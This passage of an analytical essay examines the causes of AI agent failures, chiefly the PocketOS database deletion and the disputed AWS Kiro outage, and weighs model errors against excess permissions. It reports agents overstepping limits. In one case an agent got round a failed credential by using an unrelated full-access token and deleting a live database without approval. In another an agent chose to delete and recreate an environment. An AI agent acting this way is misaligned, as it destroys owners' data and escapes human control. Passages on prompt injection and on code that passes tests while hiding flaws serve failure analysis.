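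Wu divides each failure into a trigger, an amplifier and a concealer, which correspond closely to initiating, enabling and masking factors. In the invented Hugging Face crisis, the trigger was a malformed character in web text, and the amplifier was the logging bug. Redirecting the log's output was enough to break the chain of causes, without any change to the model.

Wu therefore treats fabrication as a system problem and argues that the model's behavior followed from its training. That is true, but the false story would also have been prevented if the model had reported "this input is an error page", so hallucination passes the counterfactual test as well. In another of the four fabrications, a simple backup script produced the false content after the model call failed, so no model was at fault.

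Two of Wu's failures suggest that tightening permissions has limits. In one, the assistant saved notes in a file called HEARTBEAT.md, a name the surrounding software reserved for a control file, and every message to the user came out blank for the next 13 hours. Blocking writes to that file would have prevented the problem, but few people would have guessed that permission to write notes was dangerous.

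The longest failure lasted 60 days and came from too little permission. The Mac's security system stopped a scheduled backup from reaching an external disk. It also blocked the tools Wu used to investigate, which returned empty results that looked normal. A limit on permissions can therefore cause a silent failure unless the refusal is easy to see.

### The PocketOS deletion

In April 2026, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a car-rental software company. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, was doing a routine task and acted without human approval, according to Euronews' *An AI agent deleted a company's entire database in 9 seconds* (2026). The outage lasted more than 30 hours.

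According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses*, Jer Crane, the founder of PocketOS, had set the agent to work in a staging environment, a practice copy of the system. A credential didn't match, and the agent looked for a way around the problem instead of asking. It found a token, which is a password for programs, in an unrelated file. It used the token to send Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS, a command that deleted the storage volume holding the live database.

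The token had more access than it needed. A post on Bubbles reports that it was meant for adding and removing web domains, but Railway's own write-up, Abdelwahab's *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, confirms that it gave access to everything in the customer's account. Railway also offered tokens limited to one project or environment, but Abdelwahab admits that the sign-up process didn't make it clear which to choose.

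Railway's system didn't stop the command either. A customer who deleted a volume on Railway's website had 48 hours to undo it, but when a program sent the same request, Railway deleted the volume immediately, without asking for confirmation. Other customers were exposed to this too. In *Postgress volume lost* (2026), a support thread about a volume that disappeared on April 13, a Railway employee explains that the 48-hour window applied only to deletions through the website.

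Crane reported in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* that the backups stored with the volume were also lost, leaving PocketOS with a three-month-old copy. But Railway also kept disaster backups at another site, and it recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). Railway also extended the 48-hour delay to requests from programs.

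| Change | Likely result |
|---|---|
| The agent reports the credential problem and stops | No deletion |
| The token works only in the practice environment | No deletion |
| A person has to confirm the deletion | No deletion, if the person reads the request properly |
| Railway delays all deletions by 48 hours | A much shorter outage |
| Railway keeps no backups at another site | Permanent loss of about three months of data |

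Both the agent's behavior and the token's excess access pass the counterfactual test. The agent's part is hard to assign to one of the five factors. The agent later wrote that it had guessed. If that account is reliable, it would suggest overconfidence or a false belief about what the command would delete. The severity depended entirely on how Railway handled deletions and backups, and the same command could have caused a brief interruption or ruined the company.

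### The disputed AWS outage

Amazon and the press disagree about what caused an outage at Amazon Web Services (AWS) in December 2025. The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system* relays a Financial Times report based on four people familiar with the matter. They said that engineers let Kiro, Amazon's own coding agent, make some changes, and that it chose to "delete and recreate the environment", causing a 13-hour interruption. Employees also described another incident, involving a different Amazon coding tool.

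Amazon replied that the cause was "user error—specifically misconfigured access controls—not AI". It said the interruption was brief, affected only a cost-tracking tool in one of 39 regions, and prompted no customer inquiries. It also said the other incident hadn't affected AWS at all. In CRN's *AWS Outage Was ‘Not AI’ Caused Via Kiro Coding Tool, Amazon Confirms*, the company called AI tools' involvement a coincidence, saying any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem.

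Tech Newsday's *AWS outage tied to AI coding assistant’s mistake* (2026) also reports that Kiro had inherited its operator's elevated permissions and that a configuration error had given it more access than intended. The two accounts therefore agree that an AI tool was involved and that its access was too broad, but they differ over which of these to call the cause.

As Amazon argues, an engineer with the same access could have deleted the environment. But Kiro's involvement was a coincidence only if the outage would have happened without it, and most engineers who could delete a live system don't. If the press account of Kiro's decision is right, either correct access controls or a less drastic choice by the agent would have prevented the outage.

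Both accounts warrant caution because the press sources are anonymous and Amazon has a commercial reason to protect Kiro's reputation. A similar dispute followed some outages of Amazon's shopping site in March. Fortune (2026) reports that an internal document had listed "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents, but that the reference disappeared before the meeting where staff were due to discuss it. Amazon said that only one of the incidents involved AI, and again blamed user error for it. Counts of causes based on company statements will probably overrepresent "user error".

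Amazon now requires a colleague's review before anyone gets access to live systems. Tech Newsday's sources said that Kiro's changes normally needed approval from two people, so whichever account is right, the earlier rule probably had gaps.

### The argument from authority

Cases like these suggest a general argument that permissions matter more than anything the model does.

1. Models will sometimes make mistakes.
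2. A mistake does severe harm only if the agent has the authority to act on it.
3. Limiting that authority prevents the harm.
4. So excess authority is the main cause of severe failures.

The first premise is clearly true, but it leaves out how often the mistakes happen. When Wang and colleagues recreated the Replit deletion, some agents asked for permission and others wiped the data. A company can prevent many disasters by switching to a more careful agent, without changing any permissions. Attackers can also cause harm by planting hostile instructions in the web pages, emails and files that an agent reads, and the five factors don't cover this.

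The second premise holds for deletions and payments, but not for bad information. *Amazon puts humans further back in the loop* (Roytburg, 2026) describes a crash of Amazon's shopping site that followed "inaccurate advice" an agent had taken from an old wiki. An agent can do this kind of damage without access to a live system, because a person with access can act on its advice.

The third premise is true of many severe failures. A token limited to the practice environment would have saved PocketOS's database, and a separate account without deletion rights would have saved the website wiped in July. But the limit has to cover everything the agent can reach. PocketOS's agent looked for another token after its own credential failed, so restricting only that credential wouldn't have helped. Limits can also prevent harm but make an agent useless, as they would if a shop's refund agent couldn't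 make payments.

Even if all three premises were true, the conclusion wouldn't follow. They imply that severe harm needs both a mistake and the authority to act on it, which doesn't make either one the main cause. Suppose, hypothetically, that an agent mistakenly attempts a destructive action in 1 of every 10,000 tasks, its permissions allow half of these attempts, and each allowed action costs $50,000. The expected loss is 0.0001 × 0.5 × $50,000, or $2.50 per task. Cutting the share that the permissions allow from 50% to 5% reduces the loss to 25 cents, and so does making the attempts ten times rarer.

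The two improvements are equal in theory, but a company can change a token's permissions in an afternoon, while it has to wait for a model developer to produce a more careful model. It may also be unable to verify that the new model achieves a rate of 1 in 100,000. That is a very good reason to fix permissions first. It shows that authority is the easiest cause to remove, which is a different claim from the one in the conclusion.

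### Conditions and causes

A defender of the model-centered view could go further and say that a missing barrier isn't a cause. When a dropped match burns down a house, people blame the match and not the oxygen, though the fire needed both. By this reasoning, the agent's command destroyed PocketOS's database, and the broad token was only a condition that made it possible.

The counterfactual test can't settle this, because both the match and the oxygen pass it. People usually decide by asking what was abnormal. Oxygen is normally present, but if a fire starts in a laboratory meant to be oxygen-free, the leak that let the oxygen in is an obvious cause. An account-wide token for managing web domains is more like the leak, because the normal practice is to give a program only the access it needs. So is Kiro's access, which was broader than Amazon had intended.

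Railway's immediate deletions are a less obvious case. Abdelwahab points out that Railway's interface had always carried out any authenticated request at once, and that customers' scripts relied on this. A script deletes a volume only if a programmer wrote that instruction, so the lack of a delay was a normal condition for years. It became dangerous when customers began using agents, which could issue a deletion that no programmer had written. The agent and the old design were each working normally by their own standards, and the failure came from combining them.

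Which factor counts as the cause of a failure also depends on what the failure is compared with. If an agent had the same broad token during hundreds of harmless tasks and one disaster, the token can't explain why that one task went wrong, so the explanation must lie in what the agent did. If two companies use the same agent and only one loses its database, the permissions are the more likely explanation. Investigators who read transcripts compare runs and so tend to blame the model, while security engineers compare systems and tend to blame the agent's access.

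Wu's record gives a practical reason to look beyond the trigger, because every recurrence in it followed a repair that had fixed only the immediate fault. Malformed characters and odd outputs will always occur, but a system's owner can find and fix the parts that spread and hide them. The record covers only one system, but the reasoning probably applies to most agents.

### Harm within permitted work

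Some harms remain even when an agent has only the access its job requires. In *Plausible but Wrong*, Rawat tested a research agent on 18 astrophysics tasks. In the simpler of two settings, the main failure was code that ran without errors but gave plausible, inaccurate results. Supplying background information about the field raised the agent's score from about 0 to 0.85. Stricter permissions would not have prevented the failure, because the agent's job was to write and run that code.

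Coding agents have the same problem because they must be able to change code, and a limit that allows a correct change will normally allow an insecure one too. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examined 1,030 runs of seven agent frameworks on security-related tasks and confirmed 170 silent failures (about 17%) that the usual checks had missed.

A $100 limit on the refund agent's payments prevents a single large loss but not many small ones. If the agent refunds $84 instead of $54.04 to 1,000 customers, the shop loses almost $30,000, even though every payment is within the limit. The customers have no reason to complain, and the records will list 1,000 successful refunds. Comparing each payment with the price in the order record would catch the error.

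The missing comparison is a design fault, but if every missing check counts, every failure becomes the system's fault, just as nearly every mistake becomes a hallucination under a broad enough definition. The claim about permissions is more useful if it means only that the agent had access its task didn't need. That explains the PocketOS deletion well, but it doesn't explain the $30,000 at all.
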